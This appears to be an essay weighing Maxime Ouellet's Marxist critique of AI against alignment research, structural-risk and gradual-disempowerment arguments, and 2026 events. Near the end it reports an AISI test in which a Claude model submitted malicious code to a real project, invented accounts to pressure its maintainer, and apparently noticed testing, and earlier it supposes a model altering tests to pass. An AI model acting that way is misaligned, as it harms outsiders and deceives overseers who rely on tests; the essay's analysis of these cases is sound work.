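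Ouellet supports the connection with the case of Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built an early neural network in the 1950s. Rosenblatt did draw on Hayek, but he cited *The Sensory Order*, Hayek's book about how the brain classifies sensations, and not his economics. Hayek also concluded that no central office could collect the knowledge scattered among individuals, yet Google and Amazon try to gather as much of it as they can. Ouellet can call their methods the fulfilment of Hayek's thought only by leaving out that conclusion.

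His economic evidence is stronger. He cites Montalban and colleagues, economists who concluded that platforms grew out of the finance-led economy and still depend on it. Uber, for example, was founded in 2009 and did not make an annual operating profit until 2023, so for more than a decade investors decided whether it would survive. Durand Folco and Martineau are right that work and daily life have changed a great deal since 2008, but it is hard to argue that algorithms have replaced finance as the organising principle if financial markets still determine which companies can afford to build them.

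### Ouellet and English-language AI ethics

Ouellet criticises the book partly for relying on English-language writers on AI ethics, though he relies on some himself. He takes from Yarden Katz, a critic of the AI industry, the suspicion that technology companies relabelled their data analysis as "artificial intelligence" to promote it. He also draws on the American scholar David Golumbia, who wrote *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), for the argument that people express and judge things in language in ways that computer code cannot reproduce. Ouellet shares the concern in AI ethics about the power of a few companies, but thinks that many writers in the field don't take their criticism far enough.

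Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that companies should reveal more about the algorithms they use to rate people's credit or rank search results. Ouellet calls this kind of criticism necessary but insufficient, because it does not explain the structures of capitalism. A bank that published its whole scoring formula would still have reasons to collect as much data as it could.

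He is harder on Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how firms predict users' behaviour and sell the predictions to advertisers. He groups her with critics who defend a "good capitalism" that respects consumers' choices, and says she forgets that marketers tracked consumers long before Google. He adds that Durand Folco and Martineau, like Zuboff, worry mainly about the individual's loss of autonomy and neglect society's loss of the power to make its own institutions. Durand Folco and Martineau themselves object that the capitalists Zuboff describes don't seem to exploit any workers.

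Ouellet's point about history is a fair answer to Zuboff's claim that Google invented something new around 2001. The charge about consumer choice is weaker, because Zuboff does not think people can protect themselves by choosing better products, and she calls for new laws and collective action.

Ouellet also objects to theories built around the victims of AI, an approach he associates with Kate Crawford (*Atlas of AI*, 2021). He says these theories turn capitalism into a thing that oppresses people, and then define those people by a fixed class, race or gender. This describes Crawford poorly, since she writes at length about mines, warehouses and the state. It is not much fairer to Durand Folco and Martineau, whom Ouellet himself quotes as saying that domination is more than discrimination against particular groups.

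The sociologist Philippe de Grosbois replied to this objection in the same issue of Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme as Ouellet's article. He warned that critics who describe a total technological domination neglect the people whom existing systems already harm. He also called AI mediocre and gave driverless cars as an example. That claim is now dated, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but his warning does not depend on it.

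De Grosbois opened his article with lines by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist and poet whose research shows what attention to particular victims can achieve. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a second test the next year, all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

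Privacy law has provided remedies too. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search tool for police. Canadian privacy commissioners found in 2021 that the company had broken the law, and Québec's regulator ordered it to stop collecting images of people in the province and delete those it had already collected.

Ouellet could rightly answer that a program which recognises every face equally well is a better tool for watching everyone. But research on errors and bias also gave campaigners evidence when San Francisco and Boston debated facial recognition, and both cities banned their own departments from using it. Studying particular victims helped to produce the kind of general, publicly debated rule that Ouellet defends.

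Some English-language critics are as concerned with structure as Ouellet is. In *Artificial Power* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, the New York research group that Crawford co-founded, Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argue that people should judge AI by the power it gives a few companies, and not only by the faults of particular systems. Ouellet could accept most of their analysis, which does not depend on a theory of value. Their recommendations to campaigners include organising workers and demanding strict rules that do not rely on companies to assess themselves. Ouellet's theory adds a reason to doubt that breaking up the largest firms would be enough, because smaller firms would still have to automate to keep up with their rivals.

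### AI enthusiasm and investors' money

In the review, Ouellet says that the financial community produces the excitement about generative AI to keep up hopes of future revenue, as he had said earlier of the "fourth industrial revolution". Company accounts can help to test this claim. He draws on the economist André Orléan, who argues that share prices depend on a convention, a belief about the future that investors hold in common. Firms that live on rent need such a belief, because their assets are worth only what investors expect them to earn.

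OpenAI's results give him some support. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received, which it could do only because investors expected it to earn much more later. But its revenue had almost tripled in a year, and most of the people and businesses that pay for ChatGPT have no stake in OpenAI's valuation, so investors' hopes cannot explain why they pay.

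Anthropic's share offering shows how much share prices depend on expectations. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The closing price on the first day, November 19, valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. According to *Fortune* (December 2026), the shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above it by December 4. Anthropic's sales are unlikely to have changed nearly that much in two weeks.

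The AI industry therefore depends on investors' shared beliefs, as Ouellet says, but his claim that finance produces the enthusiasm goes too far. OpenAI's losses are also hard to reconcile with his account of rent. Copying a chatbot costs almost nothing, but every answer uses chips and electricity, so OpenAI has large running costs that a patent owner does not. Investors may be betting that only a few firms will survive and that those firms will be able to charge rent.

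Even a crash would not prove that the excitement was unfounded. Ouellet describes the technology crash of 2000 as the bursting of a huge speculative bubble in intangible assets. People kept using the internet afterwards, and Google and Amazon grew into the monopolies he now criticises.

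## Ouellet's theory and the fear that AI will escape human control

Investors who buy a share of AI's future income are betting that the systems will become far more capable. Many of the researchers who build them expect the same, and some fear that this poses an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. Some of them work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Ouellet does not appear to have written about existential risk, alignment, or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) since 2024.

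The closest thing to a statement on this fear comes from Ouellet's colleagues. *Plateformes, IA générative et régulation algorithmique* is a call for papers for a 2025 conference, issued by GRISQ, a surveillance research group to which Ouellet belonged in 2021. It mentions that former engineers had called generative AI an existential threat to humanity, then turns to the power of the technology giants over news and culture. The call cites Ouellet, but he was not one of the organisers, so it is evidence of his colleagues' interests rather than his own views.

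Ouellet's remarks on this fear date from 2021 and fill a few sentences. He takes from Yarden Katz the argument that news stories about machines overtaking human intelligence hide the worldwide spread of a neoliberal rule by numbers. This argument is about how the stories affect their audience, so it could be correct even if machines did overtake people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI catastrophes worried more about catastrophes, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. A survey cannot show what newspapers and legislators neglect, so part of Katz's argument is still open.

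Ouellet called the mass replacement of human workers by AI "hypothétique". He was sure only that the blind pursuit of growth would make work more insecure for most people in the digital economy. The history he tells elsewhere supports his caution. In *L'Internet des objets*, Ouellet (2020) recalls that Norbert Wiener expected automation to dominate the economy within about two decades of 1950, and warned that anyone who competed with the machines would have to accept the working conditions of a slave. Twenty years later, most rich countries had close to full employment. But by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and mass replacement is a much more practical question than it was when Ouellet set it aside.

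### Bengio's change of mind

Ouellet's longest comment on any AI researcher is a footnote about Yoshua Bengio, whose ties to the technology firms he had already pointed out. It discusses a 2014 chapter in which Bengio applied ideas from machine learning to culture. Bengio proposed that a brain, like a neural network, can get stuck on a poor solution while it learns, and that ideas from other people can free it. He argued that good ideas then spread by imitation, much as the biologist Richard Dawkins had compared the spread of ideas to that of genes. According to Ouellet, Bengio wanted to encourage this with a diversity of opinions online and with automated ratings that would detect ideas that spread well without being good. Ouellet thought this was almost word for word what Facebook said about false news when it wanted to escape the rules that bind newspapers and broadcasters. He concluded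 that AI research spreads the companies' ideology as well as supplying their products.

This is partly unfair, because Bengio was not repeating Facebook's defence. His chapter appeared two years before the 2016 American election turned false news into a crisis for the company. The resemblance may still show that he and Facebook's engineers both tended to treat a political question about public speech as a problem of filtering.

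Bengio later changed his mind about superintelligence. In his blog post *Superintelligence*, a response to a newspaper article of January 2022, he wrote that the best researchers could not seriously predict when AI would surpass the human brain, except in a science fiction film. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that is trying to build AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Storchan (2026) names him as one of the most listened-to critics of superintelligence.

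A follower of Ouellet would notice that LawZero's first donors included Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by Eric Schmidt, whose tweet Ouellet had used as evidence of what the technology firms wanted from Canada. But industry ties are a poor guide to what these researchers believe. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award and had similar links to business, yet they disagreed about the dangers of AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about them, while LeCun, who was then at Meta, dismissed them. Ouellet's criticism explains how the field got its money, but not whether Bengio is right to be afraid.

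### Where the danger lies

Bengio and other alignment researchers look for danger in the AI system itself. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs that pass a set of tests, and the model learns to alter the tests. Everyone at the company wanted working programs, but the training rewarded passing the tests. This is misalignment, and it is a system-level risk because the harm comes from how one system behaves. A government that saw misalignment as the main danger would require tests before release, make companies report incidents, pay for alignment research and keep the power to stop a release.

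Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI governance, argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this leaves out incentives. People usually sort the dangers of technology into accidents and misuse, and in both cases they look for the machine or the person closest to the harm. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking, apparently because they feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors. Better software might have saved the pedestrian, but so might less pressure to impress. This kind of harm is a structural risk, and a government can reduce it by changing rivals' incentives. It can set binding safety standards for all of them, make companies pay for the harm they cause, and set up inspections so that each side can check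 that the others are keeping an agreement.

Ouellet's theory also concerns structural risk, but he locates its source deeper, in the pursuit of value itself. Even if a company obeyed every safety rule and its systems did exactly what it wanted, the need to grow would still push it to automate more activities. Ouellet has not said what governments should do about advanced AI. His theory implies that they should decide by public law which activities no one may automate, even if this reduces growth, and that in the long run a society would have to stop organising production around value.

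Ouellet's theory differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account on how much a safety treaty could achieve. If every AI company in the world signed one, and inspectors could enforce it, the race to cut corners on safety would end, and so would most of the danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. On Ouellet's theory, the companies would still have to expand, so they would keep replacing human judgement, though more carefully.

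A second case favours Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The Soviet Union raced the United States to build nuclear weapons even though it had no private companies chasing profit. Some value-form critics reply that the Soviet economy was also based on value, because it measured wealth by labour and pushed for growth. But fear of the other side's missiles is a simpler explanation. Two states that had abolished capitalism could still race to build dangerous AI.

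### A capitalism that continues without people

Ouellet comes closest to the fear of losing control when he describes capital. Marx called capital an "automatic subject". An investor puts in money to get more money back, then has to invest the larger sum for the same purpose, and the process never ends. Owners and managers carry it out, but none of them sets its direction, and those who refuse are replaced. Ouellet adds that capital only becomes an automatic subject in the full sense when it takes physical form in a system of machines. He calls capital a social machine from which technical machines follow, and AI the technical form of capital's abstract logic.

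He also quotes the philosopher Jean Vioulac, who sees the last three centuries of technology as one long effort to make action, calculation and decision independent of human beings. People handed these tasks to machines to remove human error, and Vioulac thinks that logic ends in treating human beings themselves as an error.

Ouellet gives a concrete example of this in his article on the internet of things, the network of household and industrial objects that carry sensors and exchange data. In the 1950s the economist Friedrich Pollock saw a contradiction in automation, because machines could do almost anything in an economy except buy the goods they made. Ouellet thinks Amazon was working on a way around this contradiction. The company's replenishment service let a household appliance order laundry soap when the supply ran low. In the warehouse that shipped the soap, software tracked each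 worker's pace and could issue warnings or dismissals without a supervisor's input. He wrote that the loop would be closed once drones or driverless vans made the delivery.

The example is weaker than it looks because Amazon automated only the ordering. The household still paid for the soap out of somebody's wages and could cancel the service. Pollock's contradiction would disappear only if machines, or the companies that own them, bought mainly from one another.

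Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider that possibility in *Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist book on AI. Ouellet quotes their warning to socialists who hope that AI will end capitalism by itself. They think there is a good chance that AI will instead lead to a capitalism that continues without humans.

The quotation causes a problem for his theory. If value is measured by human labour time, an economy with no human workers produces no value and is no longer capitalist in Marx's sense. *Inhuman Power* answers that a machine with general intelligence might count as a worker, because capital needs labour, whatever kind of body performs it. Ouellet cites the conclusion without saying whether he accepts this step. If he does, value loses its special tie to human beings; otherwise, he needs another name for the system that would continue without them.

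In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues, some of them alignment researchers, reach a similar conclusion without using Marx's theory of value. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders, so people can put pressure on them by striking, refusing to cooperate or taking their money elsewhere. As AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, each organisation has a reason to use it, and those that hold back lose ground to others. People gradually lose their bargaining power, and institutions can come to serve human needs less well without any AI system seizing power. Companies that depend less on human workers can also lobby for laws that suit them, so people's economic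 losses make political losses more likely. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

Ouellet could agree with much of this. In both accounts, competition drives an outcome that nobody plans, and a society loses the ability to direct itself while its companies and offices keep running. But Ouellet argues that people were already serving an impersonal process in the nineteenth-century factory, and that AI completes this process. Kulveit and colleagues place the break in the future, because factory owners still needed their workers.

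The history of the labour movement fits the second account better. Workers won shorter hours and the vote under capitalism, and threatening to strike was one of their most effective tactics. Ouellet's theory explains why owners kept looking for machines to replace them, but it doesn't explain much about why wages and political rights improved so much in the meantime. It also gives governments less practical guidance. If human influence depends on institutions needing people, a government can track how much its own offices and its largest industries still need them, and reserve some decisions for people before that need is gone. This is close to the public limits on technology that Ouellet wants, but the second account makes it clearer when such limits would come too late.

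### Can a machine be an agent?

Ouellet's theory conflicts most sharply with alignment research over which actions can be attributed to machines. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that objects act in social life alongside people. Ouellet answers that attributing agency to digital technologies is what Marx meant by fetishism. By this reasoning, an alignment researcher who reports that a model deceived its testers seems to make the same mistake.

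Ouellet's own writing makes the charge harder to defend. In the article on connected objects, he says that Marx's commodities came to life only as a metaphor, whereas watches, thermostats and cars that communicate with each other are animated "bien réellement" (really). He also writes about capital as if it had a will, saying that it "ne tolère pas" (does not tolerate) conditions it has not set for itself. He would explain that this is shorthand for what millions of people do under a pressure none of them chose. But an alignment researcher can give the same kind of explanation for a neural network. People chose the data and the rewards, training adjusted billions of numbers, and the resulting system has tendencies that nobody chose. Calling it an agent means that it selects actions by their likely effect on some goal, which requires neither consciousness nor independence from its makers.

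In a 1960 article on the consequences of automation, Wiener warned that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. Ouellet treats cybernetics as a science for controlling society, but leaves out that Wiener, its founder, also described how its machines might escape control.

The charge of fetishism is fair when an explanation stops at the machine. Two events of 2026 show how much this matters in practice.

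### A delay and a test

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

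A firm with a strong product and plenty of money has some room to slow down, which a theory that treats competition as a constant and equal pressure on every firm does not account for. The logic of the chair trade implies that slowing down should have been very dangerous for a company that had sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier, but four days after the announcement its shares were still well above their offer price.

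Ouellet's theory fits the size of the effect better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The delay bound no other company, and Anthropic's research continued. Antitrust law also limits how far rivals can agree to slow down, so in this case the law protects the race that Ouellet wants it to restrain.

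On this estimate, then, Ouellet's claim that one owner's good intentions change little still holds. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have predicted the same result from incentives alone. The case would favour Ouellet's theory of value only if companies kept up the pace after a binding agreement had ended their rivalry, and no such agreement exists.

The second event is much harder for him. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario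 and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

Competition can explain why companies want models with strong computer skills, since customers pay for them. People at the institute also chose the conditions of the test. But nobody stood to profit from the attack, and the need to accumulate value does not explain why a model would attack a stranger's project and invent people to help it. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. They came from the same company in the same market, so the difference probably lies in the models and how Anthropic trained them. Some of the improvement may be illusory, since the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. To find out, an investigator has to study the system, and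 Ouellet's theory would not tell her what to look for.

Ouellet's warning about fetishism still applies to how people assign the blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is a useful description of its behaviour, but a model can't pay damages or answer to a parliament. If a similar attack did real harm, the company that trained the model and the people who ran it would have to answer for it. Ouellet's concern for law is more helpful here than his theory of value.

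### Correlations and a proof

Ouellet's doubts about AI also rest on his view that neural networks find correlations without understanding causes. He called this pure induction in 2021 and a naive empiricism in his 2024 review. If neural networks could do no more than this, the fear of superintelligence would be much less convincing.

Number theory is a good place to test the claim, because patterns are such weak evidence there. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number gives too high an answer in every case anyone has computed. A system that learned only from examples would conclude that it is always too high. In 1914, J. E. Littlewood proved that the formula is also too low infinitely often. The first such case probably lies near a number with more than 300 digits, far beyond any list of examples.

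The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, was in a similar position. Computers had confirmed trillions of cases, but this had brought no one closer to a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

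This refutes the claim that neural networks can only find correlations. Claude learned from a vast amount of text by statistical methods, and this enabled it to help construct a chain of deductions that covers infinitely many cases. Ouellet might reply that Lean did the reasoning, since it works by explicit rules, as the older symbolic AI did. But Lean can check a proof only after someone or something has found it, and mathematicians had failed to find this one for more than 160 years.

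The proof also bears on Ouellet's account of the origins of computing. He describes how the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to free mathematics from human intuition, and how Alan Turing, in answering one of Hilbert's questions, showed that no machine can settle every mathematical statement. Ouellet sees this as the moment when the machine began to replace the thinking subject. Turing's result still holds, but it never ruled out a machine proving a particular statement.

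A narrower version of Ouellet's claim still holds. Proving that something must be true is different from knowing why a neighbourhood is poor or what ought to be done about it. A welfare office that scores applicants by their resemblance to past cases still relies on correlations, however well another system does mathematics. Ouellet objects to what such an office has chosen to do, and this objection doesn't depend on any limit to what neural networks can learn.

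His worry about knowledge that no longer needs human understanding has become more serious. The Lean proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take about 46 years to read at 1,000 lines a day. Five days later a version of 76,000 lines appeared, which would take eleven weeks at the same pace. Mathematicians can still study the shorter proof until they understand it, but they knew the theorem was true before any of them had done so.
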